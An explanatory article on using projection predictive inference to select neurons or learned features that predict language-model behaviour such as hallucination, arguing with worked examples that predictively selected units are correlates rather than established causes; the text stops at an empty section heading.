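# Features chosen for prediction and claims about causes: predictive projection in neural network internals

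## What is being selected, and what a causal claim about it says

Predictive projection is a statistical method for replacing a large model with a small one. A statistician first builds the model that predicts best, using every available input, and then looks for a smaller model that uses only a few of those inputs and gives nearly the same predictions. The method comes from regression, where the inputs are things like age or blood pressure. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks do something similar when they search hundreds of thousands of internal quantities for the handful that predict what the network will do. Both kinds of search produce a short list of items that predict well together, which does not establish that those items are causes.

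*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws up such a list for hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. Gao and colleagues asked six models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a sparse probe, a simple classifier with a penalty that makes it use few inputs, to tell wrong answers from right ones by the activity of the model's neurons. The probe needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. For Mistral-7B, it classified 78.4% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for a probe that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

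The 78.4% predictive accuracy cannot show whether those neurons make the model give false answers. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, predictive accuracy shows only correlation, and showing causation takes an intervention. Knowing what a neuron is and what the selection optimises helps explain why.

### Neurons, layers and learned features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any point the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. After the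 last layer, a final step turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a feedforward network, whose units are the neurons discussed here. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the stream. The layer multiplies each activation by a fixed vector belonging to that neuron and adds all the products to the stream. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the hallucination result on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that still has 348,160 neurons, with 10,240 in each of its 34 layers.

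A high activation can go with a tiny vector, so Gao and colleagues gave their probe a ratio instead of the raw activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 and its vector has length 0.2, the neuron adds a vector of length 0.6 to the stream. If the whole feedforward output has length 12, the ratio is 0.6/12, or 5%. Gao and colleagues describe this as a measure of causal efficacy, which is too strong. The ratio measures the size of what a neuron adds, and a large addition may not affect the answer. Later layers may take no input from that direction of the stream, or may erase what was added there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out what earlier layers put in the stream.

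Single neurons are also awkward units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as storing more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. A layer with N neurons has room for only N features if each feature needs a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks fit in more by letting directions overlap, which does little harm when the features rarely occur together. Because of this overlap, researchers can't match neurons to concepts one by one.

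Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. As *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes it, an encoder maps one layer's activations into a larger space in which only a few units may be active at once, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from those few. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the encoder as

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}),$$

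where $x$ is the vector of activations, $c$ holds the values of the new units, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt $x$ plus a penalty on the total size of $c$. Each unit comes with a fixed direction, so the autoencoder might rebuild a given $x$ as 2.1 times direction 40 plus 0.7 times direction 9,113 and nothing else. Such a direction is a learned feature, and 2.1 is the activation of feature 40 on that input. (Statisticians also say "feature", but they mean any input to a regression.)

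The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units and contains no term for the language model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that several different dictionaries can do about equally well on this objective. A learned feature may be easier to name than a neuron, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be a cause of the model's behaviour.

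### Posteriors, predictions and the distance between them

Predictive projection is Bayesian, and it rests on three ideas from probability.

A posterior distribution describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is, given the data. Suppose the unknown is how often a model's answers are false when a certain neuron is active, and the only possible rates are 50% and 80%, equally plausible at the start. Of four answers observed with the neuron active, three are false. The probability of that result is 0.25 under the first rate and 0.41 under the second. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the posterior, which is 0.38 for the 50% rate and 0.62 for the 80% rate.

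A predictive distribution describes the next observation instead. It averages the predictions of all the candidate values, weighting each by its posterior probability. The probability that the fifth answer is false is 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8, or about 0.69. This lies between the candidate rates of 50% and 80% because it is still uncertain which one is right.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution $q$ stands in for another, $p$:

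$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p; q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. If $p$ assigns probability 0.69 to a false answer and $q$ assigns 0.6, the divergence is about 0.017 (in natural logarithms). It is 0.074 if $q$ assigns 0.5, and 0.82 if $q$ assigns 0.99, because $q$ then leaves only 0.01 for an outcome to which $p$ assigns 0.31. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number.

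### Projecting a large model onto a small one

Applying these tools to a neural network involves three models. The language model is the object of study. The reference model is a regression that predicts some behaviour of the language model, such as false answers, from all the recorded activations. The restricted model is a smaller regression that is limited to a few of those activations. The posterior is a distribution over the regression's coefficients, not over the language model's weights.

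Predictive projection fits the restricted model to the reference model's predictions rather than directly to the data, by minimizing the divergence between the two predictive distributions. It maps each plausible setting of the reference model's coefficients to its nearest counterpart in the restricted model, and these counterparts form the projected posterior. *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) explains why using a reference model helps. Noise in the raw outcomes obscures their relation to the inputs. A good reference model's predictions have much of that noise removed, so the useful inputs are easier to identify from them.

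The idea goes back to Dennis Lindley, who in 1968 considered linear regression in which some inputs would be missing at prediction time, and solved the problem by hand. Goutis and Robert (1998), in *Model Choice in Generalized Linear Models*, made it a general method for comparing models. For each parameter value of the full model, they computed the closest point in the restricted model and the distance to it. They then used the posterior distribution of that distance to judge whether the smaller model was adequate. Dupuis and Robert developed the approach further in 2003, focusing on selecting inputs. In knowledge distillation, a closely related method in machine learning, engineers train a small network to imitate a large one, though mostly to save memory and time.

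Gao and colleagues selected hallucination neurons by fitting a probe directly to the labels "true" and "false", without the reference model used in predictive projection. Both procedures keep an input if it helps a small model predict, and this shared criterion is what matters for causal claims.

Piironen and colleagues separate two problems that are both called feature selection. One is to find a minimal subset of inputs that predicts well, so that adding more barely helps. The other is to find every input statistically related to the outcome, which is often much harder. Projection addresses the first, so it can leave out an input because it has already selected a similar one. An input's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it is irrelevant. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, found that with sensible priors (the plausibilities one assigns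 before seeing data), the big model usually predicts at least as well as a smaller selected one. They still recommend projection where cost or explainability calls for fewer inputs.

Finding causes is a third problem, which solving the other two does not solve. A recurring example in *Advances in projection predictive inference* (McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, 2023) is predicting body fat from as few as possible of 13 inexpensive measurements, using data on 251 people. McLatchie and colleagues state that the result has no causal interpretation. A waist measurement predicts body fat very well, but pulling the tape tighter to get a smaller measurement does not reduce body fat.

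### What a causal claim adds

Pulling the tape is a crude intervention, and a causal claim is a claim about what interventions would do. To intervene in a network, we set, scale or remove an activation while the network processes an input, let the rest of the computation run, and observe the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. A neuron is a cause of a behaviour if altering its activation in this way changes the behaviour, and a correlate if it helps to predict the behaviour but altering it would not change that behaviour.

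In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. A certain neuron is active on 240 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones. The answer is therefore wrong 77% of the time when the neuron is active and 9% of the time when it is silent, so a probe trained to predict wrong answers would pick this neuron. The same 1,000 questions are then run again with the neuron held at zero. If the model now gets 180 wrong, the neuron is a cause. If it makes the same 300 mistakes, the neuron still predicts wrong answers but is only a correlate, at least for this intervention on these questions.

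Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern theory of causal inference, sorted such questions into three levels, which apply to the neuron as follows.

1. Association: the neuron tends to be active when the model is about to give a false answer.
2. Intervention: holding the neuron at zero lowers the share of false answers on these questions.
3. Counterfactual: on this particular question, which the model got wrong, it would have answered correctly had the neuron been silent.

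Evidence from one level doesn't justify claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold another concept that affects both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. The researcher still can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

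The second and third levels can also differ in the invented example. Suppose that with the neuron set to zero the model still gets 300 questions wrong, but 40 of those were right before, and 40 that were wrong before are now right. The average effect is zero, but the neuron made the difference between a right and a wrong answer on 80 questions.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without extra supervision, though there is some room to disagree. Unlike a doctor, who cannot go back and treat the same patient differently, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. If the random choices in sampling stay fixed, the researcher can directly observe what that change would have done in the original run. Joshi and colleagues allow a claim of this kind for a single run. Wider claims are harder to verify because they depend on what else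 the researcher holds fixed and on how the result carries over to other prompts.

Everyday research language is less precise than Pearl's levels. "The neuron predicts false answers" is a claim of association, which a probe or a projection can support. Saying that the neuron "influences false answers" is a claim about intervention, so it needs an experiment and should specify the alteration, the prompts and the measure of behaviour. Gao and colleagues ran such an experiment, multiplying the activations of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They measured forms of over-compliance, such as accepting a false premise or giving in to a user's mistaken objection, so their causal evidence is mostly about these behaviours rather than the trivia errors used to select the neurons.

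The strongest claim is that the neuron is the mechanism, which implies that the behaviour depends on this neuron and that no other route through the network would produce it. Finding that altering the neuron has an effect does not establish either point. Cavus and colleagues measured a small effect from silencing the neurons they had selected, but declined to call them the unique location of hallucination because most had close substitutes elsewhere in the network.

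### Where the warning comes from

The statistical warning about selection and causes was written for regression and is narrow in its original form. McLatchie and colleagues give it in a short passage on treatment effects. For example, a hospital might want to learn from its records how a drug affects recovery time. If doctors give the drug mostly to the sickest patients, a regression on the drug alone makes it look harmful. If the regression also includes severity of illness, the drug's coefficient can have a causal reading. Severity then belongs to what Pearl calls the admissible set, the variables a model must include for another variable's coefficient to have a causal reading.

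A procedure that scores models only on prediction may drop severity if other inputs make up for the loss, and dropping it changes what the drug's coefficient measures. McLatchie and colleagues therefore require every submodel in the search to include the admissible set. They add that someone mainly interested in the treatment effect doesn't need selection and can use the reference model, provided that model includes the admissible set.

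That passage does not discuss neurons, so extending it to network internals is an argument rather than an established result. The two settings also differ in important ways. The hospital is studying one treatment, whereas a search through Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 candidates, none of them designated as the treatment. The hospital also has only its existing records to work from. A researcher studying a network can set any activation to any value and observe the effect, so they can test for a cause without knowing the admissible set.

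The argument for the extension is that a projection uses recorded activations and the reference model's predictions, and networks with different internal wiring could produce the same recordings. If they did, the projection would select the same features for each network, even though the causes differ.

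## Running a predictive projection on a layer of activations

To run a predictive projection on a neural network, a researcher records the network's activations on many prompts and puts them in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each neuron or learned feature. One layer of Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 questions gives a table of 2,000 rows and 10,240 columns. The rest of the procedure uses this table and a prediction of the behaviour for each row, and no step changes the activations.

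### The reference model

McLatchie and colleagues want a reference model that a statistician would be happy to use if nobody needed a smaller one. They recommend checking how much its posterior depends on the prior, whether data simulated from it resemble the real data, and how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. In *Projection predictive variable selection*, Vehtari (2018) fitted a model to the body-fat measurements. It sometimes simulated people with negative body fat, so he refitted it with a lower limit of zero. The new model explained about 72% of the variation in body fat among people left out of the fit.

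When a table has hundreds of columns or more and far fewer rows, Piironen and colleagues suggest a reference model that takes little compute to fit. They drop the columns that barely correlate with the outcome, compress the rest into a few weighted sums (they used three) that capture most of their variation, and regress the outcome on those sums. The later search still considers every original column, including those dropped from the reference model.

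The obvious reference model for a network is a dense probe, which is a regression on all the neurons in the layer. The network's own output can also serve as the reference. Piironen and colleagues point out that the projection formulas need only the reference model's predictions, which can come from any model, including a neural network. For example, if the behaviour is answering "yes" to yes-or-no questions, the network computes a probability of "yes" for each question, say 0.83, and the restricted model can be fitted directly to that probability.

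What the projection shows depends on the reference it imitates. Imitating a dense probe shows which few neurons carry nearly everything that a regression on this layer can predict about the answer. If the layer is too early to contain much about the answer, the dense probe predicts badly, and a small set of neurons can match it perfectly while predicting just as badly. Imitating the network's output shows how closely a small regression on this layer can reproduce that output. Some gap may remain even if the regression uses every neuron in the layer, because other layers contribute to the output and the network isn't a regression.

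The network's output is also not always usable. A study of hallucination, for example, needs a probe trained on labels, because whether a trivia answer is false depends on the facts and the network doesn't output a probability that its answer is false. Even when the output is usable, it comes without a posterior because a trained network has one fixed set of weights. The restricted model then gets a single best value for each coefficient instead of a projected posterior.

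### Fitting the restricted model

Suppose the researcher has already decided which columns to keep. The reference model's posterior usually takes the form of a few thousand draws, each a plausible setting of all its coefficients. For draw number $s$, written $\theta^{(s)}$, the projection finds

$$\theta_\perp^{(s)} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i^{(s)};\; Q_i(\theta)\big).$$

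Here $P_i^{(s)}$ is the reference model's predictive distribution for row $i$ of the table under draw $s$, and $Q_i(\theta)$ is the restricted model's with coefficients $\theta$. The formula gives the restricted coefficients that minimise the total divergence from the reference model's predictions over all $n$ rows. Repeating this for every draw gives the projected posterior. Working draw by draw is an approximation introduced by Goutis and Robert. In principle, a single minimisation should match the two predictive distributions averaged over all the draws, but that is too hard to compute.

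For linear and logistic regression, the minimisation is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the reference model's expected outcomes instead of the observed ones. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) calls this "fitting to the fit". If the reference model gives a question a 0.69 chance of a false answer, the restricted model's target for that question is 0.69, whether or not the answer was false.

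For a linear model with Gaussian noise there is a closed form:

$$\beta_\perp^{(s)} = (X^\mathsf{T}X)^{-1}X^\mathsf{T}\mu_*^{(s)}, \qquad \mu_*^{(s)} = Z\beta_*^{(s)}.$$

$Z$ is the full table, $X$ contains only the kept columns, and $\mu_*^{(s)}$ lists the reference model's predictions under draw $s$. The projection regresses each draw's predictions onto the kept columns by least squares.

In a toy case, we keep one neuron, leave out the intercept, and use three prompts on which the neuron's activations are 1, 2 and 2. The outcome is the log-odds of "yes". Under one draw, the reference model predicts 2, 3 and 5. The projected coefficient is (1×2 + 2×3 + 2×5)/(1 + 4 + 4) = 18/9 = 2. Under another draw, it predicts 1, 4 and 3, and the coefficient is 15/9, or about 1.67. With thousands of draws, these coefficients form a distribution.

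The projection also changes the noise term. With a coefficient of 2, the restricted model's predictions are 2, 4 and 4, which differ from the reference model's by 0, 1 and 1. The average squared difference, 0.67, is added to the noise variance, so if the reference model's variance is 1, the restricted model's is 1.67. Anything the reference model predicts from the dropped neurons turns into noise in the restricted model, so the restricted model's noise variance is never lower than the reference model's. Piironen and colleagues give this as one reason the method resists overfitting.

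Projecting thousands of draws for every candidate subset is slow. Piironen and colleagues therefore group draws with similar predictions into clusters, project each cluster's average prediction, and weight the result by the cluster's size. A single cluster gives the single-point projection. In the toy case, merging the two draws replaces their coefficients of 1.67 and 2 with a single coefficient of 1.83, so the spread is lost. In one of their examples, ten clusters gave predictions practically indistinguishable from those of the draw-by-draw projection. They estimated that clustering would cut the time for a small cross-validated search from 25–50 minutes to 4–8 seconds. McLatchie and colleagues usually search with about 20 clusters, score the candidates with 400 draws, and use all the draws only for the final model.

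### Searching for the columns to keep

Forward search starts with no neurons. At each step, it tries adding each remaining neuron and keeps the one that brings the projection closest to the reference model. This produces a ranking of neurons and a series of restricted models of growing size.

A full forward search over $p$ columns takes $p(p+1)/2 + 1$ projections. That is 92 for the 13 body measurements, about 52 million for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and about 6 × 10¹⁰ for all 348,160 feedforward neurons. At a millisecond per projection, the layer would take 15 hours and the whole model almost two years. Larger subsets take longer to project. With 2,000 prompts, the closed form fails beyond 2,000 columns because $X^\mathsf{T}X$ has no inverse.

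Researchers can avoid most of this work by stopping early. Searching all 348,160 neurons for the best 20 takes about 7 million projections, or two hours at the same speed. The other shortcut is an L1 search, which fits all the coefficients at once with a penalty on their total size:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar P_i;\; Q_i(\beta)\big) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

Here $\bar P_i$ is the reference model's prediction for row $i$, averaged over its draws. When $\lambda$ is large, every coefficient is zero. The neurons are ranked by the order in which their coefficients become nonzero as $\lambda$ falls. Piironen and colleagues use the penalty only for ranking, then project again without it. A penalty strong enough to remove most neurons also shrinks the coefficients of those that remain, which makes the small model predict worse than it could.

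The scale of the columns affects an L1 search, because a neuron whose activations are all tiny needs a large coefficient to have any effect and so incurs a larger penalty. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had learned features whose activations spanned several orders of magnitude. It divided each feature by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size, before fitting, which leaves inactive features at exactly zero.

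McLatchie and colleagues prefer forward search for final decisions, because it often finds subsets that predict better and because L1 rankings can fail when blocks of columns are highly correlated. With more than about 40 columns, they suggest using L1 to find an upper limit on the number of columns worth keeping, then running forward search up to that limit. The largest table that Piironen and colleagues tested had 22,283 gene measurements on 85 samples. Building the reference model took 96 seconds and the L1-based projection 14 seconds, including cross-validation. Gemma's full table is about 16 times as wide and has many more rows, so these times don't apply to it directly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), choosing neurons from all layers with an L1 probe took about eight hours.

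### Deciding how many to keep

To decide where to stop in the ranking, the researcher scores each restricted model by its expected log predictive density, or elpd. To estimate it, they leave each actual outcome out of the fit in turn, take the logarithm of the probability the model then gives that outcome, and add up the logarithms. A model that gives every actual outcome a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.105 per question, or −211 over 2,000 questions.

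A quick approach is to search once on all the data and cross-validate only the scores. This can make small models look better than they are, because the same data chose their columns. In the body-fat example of McLatchie and colleagues, models with more than about five measurements appeared to beat the reference model with all 13. When this happens, they repeat the search inside the cross-validation, each time using only the data that wasn't left out. Piironen and colleagues advise always doing this. The Stan website's guide to projpred, the R package for the method, also recommends including the search for final results. Vehtari's own run didn't show smaller models beating the reference model, but he repeated the search anyway. Abdomen, weight and wrist were the best three measurements in 98% of the repetitions.

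Researchers who study neural networks often have an easier option because they can usually generate more prompts. They can run the search on one set of prompts and score the results on another, provided they didn't use the second set to fit the reference model either.

McLatchie and colleagues give two rules for choosing the number of neurons, $k$. Both compare $\hat u_k$, the estimated elpd of the model with $k$ neurons, with $\hat u_*$, the estimated elpd of the reference model. The first rule picks the smallest $k$ with $\hat u_k + s_k \ge \hat u_*$, where $s_k$ is the standard error of the difference, so the estimated loss in elpd is at most one standard error. The second picks the smallest $k$ with $\hat u_k - \hat u_* \ge -4$.

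Suppose the reference model scores −820 on 2,000 questions. A model with eight neurons scores −827, with a standard error of 8 on the difference, and a model with twelve scores −823. The standard-error rule accepts eight neurons, while the four-unit rule requires twelve. McLatchie and colleagues found that the four-unit rule was more stable and led to models that predicted better, though they were sometimes larger. The four-unit rule is also very strict for large data sets, since 4 units over 2,000 questions is 0.002 per question.

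The amount of data affects both rules. If the researcher in this example used 20,000 questions, the eight-neuron model's loss would grow about tenfold, to 70, but the standard error would grow only to about 25, so eight neurons would no longer be enough. A finding that eight neurons suffice therefore depends partly on how many questions the researcher used. The choice also involves judgement. In the projpred guide's example, which has 20 candidate inputs, the author keeps six to keep the model small but says that seven or eight would be natural if accuracy mattered more.

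### How this differs from a sparse probe

A sparse probe with an L1 penalty minimises almost the same expression as the L1 search, but the probe fits the recorded labels while the search fits the reference model's predictions. Suppose the network answered two questions wrongly, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. The probe's target is 1 for both. The L1 search uses the probabilities as its targets, so the doubtful case has less influence on which neurons it selects.

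Sparse probing also tends to choose the number of neurons differently. Cavus and colleagues used one fixed penalty setting and kept every neuron with a nonzero coefficient, which gave between two and nine neurons depending on the model and the set of questions. They compared the probe's accuracy with a simple baseline, but not with a full model that it had to match. Gao and colleagues' probe beat random neurons, which is a much weaker requirement than coming within 4 units of the best available predictor.

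Some probing work comes closer to projection. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* adjusts the penalty until the probe keeps a chosen share of neurons, from 0.01% to 0.5%, then fits a second probe to those neurons alone with an L2 penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses the same two steps and credits them to Gurnee and colleagues (2023). Refitting corrects much of the excessive shrinkage, but both fits still use labels.

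Other probes don't use L1 alone for the selection. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined L1 and L2 penalties to catch both individually informative neurons and information spread over many. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, then fits an L1 probe to the top few. That ranking considers each feature alone, so several near-duplicates can all rank highly. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared the two selection methods and found that L1 did better for very small sets, but ranking by the difference in averages generally did better starting somewhere between five and ten neurons.

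How much the reference model helps depends on the data. Piironen and colleagues simulated 50 observations of 500 features, 50 of them relevant, and compared L1 selection with and without a reference model. With the reference model, refitting the selected features without the L1 penalty matched its accuracy using far fewer features than the penalised fit needed. When they used the labels instead, the same refit helped very small models but made larger ones overfit.

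They also derived when to expect a gain. If a linear model keeps $k$ columns and the reference model's errors are uncorrelated and equally variable, fitting to its predictions instead of the raw outcomes reduces the expected squared error by

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(\sigma^2 - \sigma_{\mu_*}^2 - \frac{b^2}{k}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the outcomes, $\sigma_{\mu_*}^2$ the variance of the reference model's errors, and $b^2$ measures its systematic error, as far as the kept columns can reproduce it. The gain is positive only if the reference model's predictions are closer to the truth than the raw outcomes are, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. With ten neurons and 2,000 prompts, $k/n$ is 0.005, so a reference model would barely improve the coefficients. It might still improve the choice of neurons, which is harder when there are 348,160 candidates. The formula doesn't cover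 that choice, and the evidence for better selection comes from experiments.

Those experiments weren't on language models, and there seems to be no published use of projection predictive inference on a language model's internals, only of close relatives such as sparse probes. Piironen and colleagues suggested applying it to deep networks, but their example was finding which pixels of an image mattered to a classifier, so the candidates were the network's inputs, not its neurons. Nott and colleagues list two uses of projection in interpretable machine learning, from 2018 and 2020. For activations, we have to extrapolate from other wide tables with many correlated columns, mostly of gene measurements.

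### What the method is good at

The method selects very few genes from those tables. Across five data sets, the projections of Piironen and colleagues kept between 3.7 and 8.2 genes on average, depending on the settings, while the lasso (L1-penalised regression on the labels) kept 10.8 or 20.3. Accuracy was similar, and most differences were small compared with the statistical error.

Projection is also good at excluding irrelevant variables. In *Using reference models in variable selection*, Pavone, Piironen and colleagues (2020) added random noise variables to the 13 body measurements, for a total of 100 variables. Projection kept two variables, neither of them noise. Stepwise regression, which removes variables one at a time according to a standard score, kept 23, of which 15 were noise. The two methods differ in more than the reference model, so Pavone and colleagues also ran stepwise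 regression on a reference model's predictions. Over 100 resamplings of the data, this cut the average number of noise variables selected from 48 to 25. The reference model therefore explains only part of projection's advantage.

Pavone and colleagues also repeated the projection to try to find every relevant variable, rather than a minimal set. They selected a minimal set, removed it from the candidates, and selected again from the rest, stopping when no remaining variable improved on a model with no variables. In simulations with 1,000 variables, 100 of them relevant, this selected few irrelevant variables but missed many relevant ones when data were scarce and the correlations weak. On the body-fat data with added noise, methods designed to find all relevant variables did better. McLatchie and colleagues accordingly list this task among the method's limitations, and see no clear advantage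 in using projection for it.

Someone looking for the causes of a behaviour usually wants something closer to the full list of predictive neurons. If two neurons carry the same information but only one affects the output, a minimal set needs only one of them, which may be the one with no effect.

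## How a subset that predicts well comes to contain correlates

An example with six invented neurons shows how a neuron with no effect on the output can come first in a projection. A signal z, such as how obscure the subject of a question is, varies between prompts with variance 1. Five neurons, A1 to A5, each have an activation equal to z plus independent noise of variance 1. The output Y is the mean of those five activations, so raising one of them by 1 raises Y by 0.2. The activation of a sixth neuron, B, equals z plus noise with a variance of only 0.01. No later part of the network uses B, so setting it to any value leaves Y unchanged.

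A regression on all six neurons correctly gives each A a coefficient of 0.2 and B a coefficient of 0, and it predicts Y perfectly. With this regression as the reference model, we can then look for the single neuron that best reproduces its predictions.

Y has variance 1.2, of which 1 comes from z and 0.2 from the averaged noise. B has variance 1.01 and a covariance of 1 with Y. Projecting Y onto B gives a coefficient of 1/1.01, or 0.99, and explains 1²/(1.01 × 1.2) = 82.5% of the variance of Y. A1 has variance 2 and a covariance of 1.2 with Y, so its coefficient is 0.6 and it explains 1.2²/(2 × 1.2) = 60%. B predicts better because it measures z, which all five A neurons share, with little noise. Half of A1's variance is its own noise, which enters Y with a weight of only one fifth.

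Forward search therefore starts with B, and it never removes a neuron once it has added it:

| Neurons kept | Forward search selects | Coefficient on B | Coefficient on each A | Variance explained | Same number of A neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.99 | – | 82.5% | 60% |
| 2 | B, A1 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | B and two A | 0.58 | 0.21 | 89.7% | 90% |
| 4 | B and three A | 0.38 | 0.20 | 93% | 96% |
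| 5 | B and four A | 0.19 | 0.20 | 97% | 100% |
| 6 | all | 0 | 0.20 | 100% | – |

B keeps a positive coefficient until the last real cause is in the model. For subsets of three or more neurons, an exhaustive search would leave B out, so part of the problem is that forward search can't remove a neuron once it has added it. But the best subset of one or two neurons contains B, so a better search wouldn't exclude it.

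B would still come first if it were less precise, as long as its noise variance stayed below about 0.39. Its advantage also grows when Y depends on more neurons. If Y were the mean of a hundred A neurons instead of five, a single A neuron would explain 50.5% of Y's variance and B would explain 98%, and it would take about 33 of the real causes to match B. This matters for language models, where many behaviours probably depend on a large number of neurons that each contribute a little.

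### What a projected coefficient is made of

The 0.99 on B comes entirely from neurons that the projection dropped. To see this, split the reference model's predictions into a part from the kept columns $X$ and a part from the dropped columns $W$, so that $\mu = X\beta_X + W\beta_W$. Putting this into the least-squares formula for the projection gives

$$\beta_\perp = (X^\mathsf{T}X)^{-1}X^\mathsf{T}(X\beta_X + W\beta_W) = \beta_X + \Gamma\beta_W, \qquad \Gamma = (X^\mathsf{T}X)^{-1}X^\mathsf{T}W.$$

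Each column of $\Gamma$ holds the coefficients from regressing one dropped neuron on the kept ones. So a kept neuron's projected coefficient is its coefficient in the reference model plus a sum of the dropped neurons' coefficients, weighted by its entries in $\Gamma$. Economists call this sum omitted-variable bias.

In the reference model, B has a coefficient of 0 and each of the five A neurons has a coefficient of 0.2. Regressing any A neuron on B gives a coefficient of 0.99, so when B is the only neuron in the subset, its coefficient becomes 5 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.99. When A1 is added, four A neurons remain outside the subset. Regressing one of them on B and A1 gives coefficients of 0.980 for B and 0.0098 for A1. B's coefficient therefore falls to 4 × 0.2 × 0.980 = 0.78, and A1's becomes 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.0098 = 0.21.

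The coefficients of real causes also include contributions from dropped neurons. When A1 is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.6, three times its actual effect, because it includes 0.1 from each of the four dropped neurons. Adding B brings A1's coefficient almost back to its actual effect, because B is a proxy for the shared signal, which belongs to the admissible set here.

The absorbed term vanishes when the dropped neurons have no effect in the reference model or are uncorrelated with the kept ones. Neither condition depends on sample size. The standard error on B's coefficient is about 0.01 with 2,000 prompts and about 0.001 with 200,000, but the estimate is close to 0.99 in both cases. That value is correct for predicting Y from B, but it is off by 0.99 as an estimate of what changing B would do.

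Something like B seems to occur among learned features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most when translated directly into output probabilities. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much the 20 tokens gain in probability when the feature is amplified on a neutral prompt. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

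One layer-8 feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary. At a medium setting, the model wrote a sentence about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect. At a high setting, it kept repeating the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers apparently use this feature, so it isn't as inert as B. It is a correlate of the word "primary" and a cause of what the model writes after that word, so anyone making a causal claim about it has to specify which behaviour they mean.

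Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering. Both results are about steering performance, so they don't show how many of the rejected features have no effect at all.

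### Neurons that respond to the answer

Neuron B and the output have a common cause. A neuron can also predict a behaviour because it responds to that behaviour. Language models write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them wrong. Neuron C, recorded on the last token of the question, helps to produce the wrong answers. It is active before 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. Neuron E, recorded on the answer itself, responds to names that don't fit the question. It is active on 95% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

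A classifier that uses C is right 70% of the time, and one that uses E is right 95% of the time. If C and E are related only through whether the answer is wrong, adding C to the second classifier never changes its prediction, because an active E multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 19 and an inactive C only divides them by 2.3. Adding C would still make the probabilities slightly more accurate, but E is the better choice for a small model. Silencing E can't change the wrong name, however, because the name has already been written.

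Gao and colleagues trained their hallucination probe on neuron contributions at the answer tokens. A model computes its activations on an answer token after it has chosen that token, so some of the selected neurons could be like E. Their scaling experiments don't rule this out, because the experiments altered the selected neurons together, and a group can have an effect even if several of its members merely respond to the answer.

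Recording activations on the last token of the question removes this problem, but the same problem can still occur inside the network. If the answer is in effect determined by layer 10, a neuron in layer 20 may respond to that answer without contributing to it, and the neuron's activation may be easier to decode than anything that helped determine the answer.

### Neurons that only cancel noise

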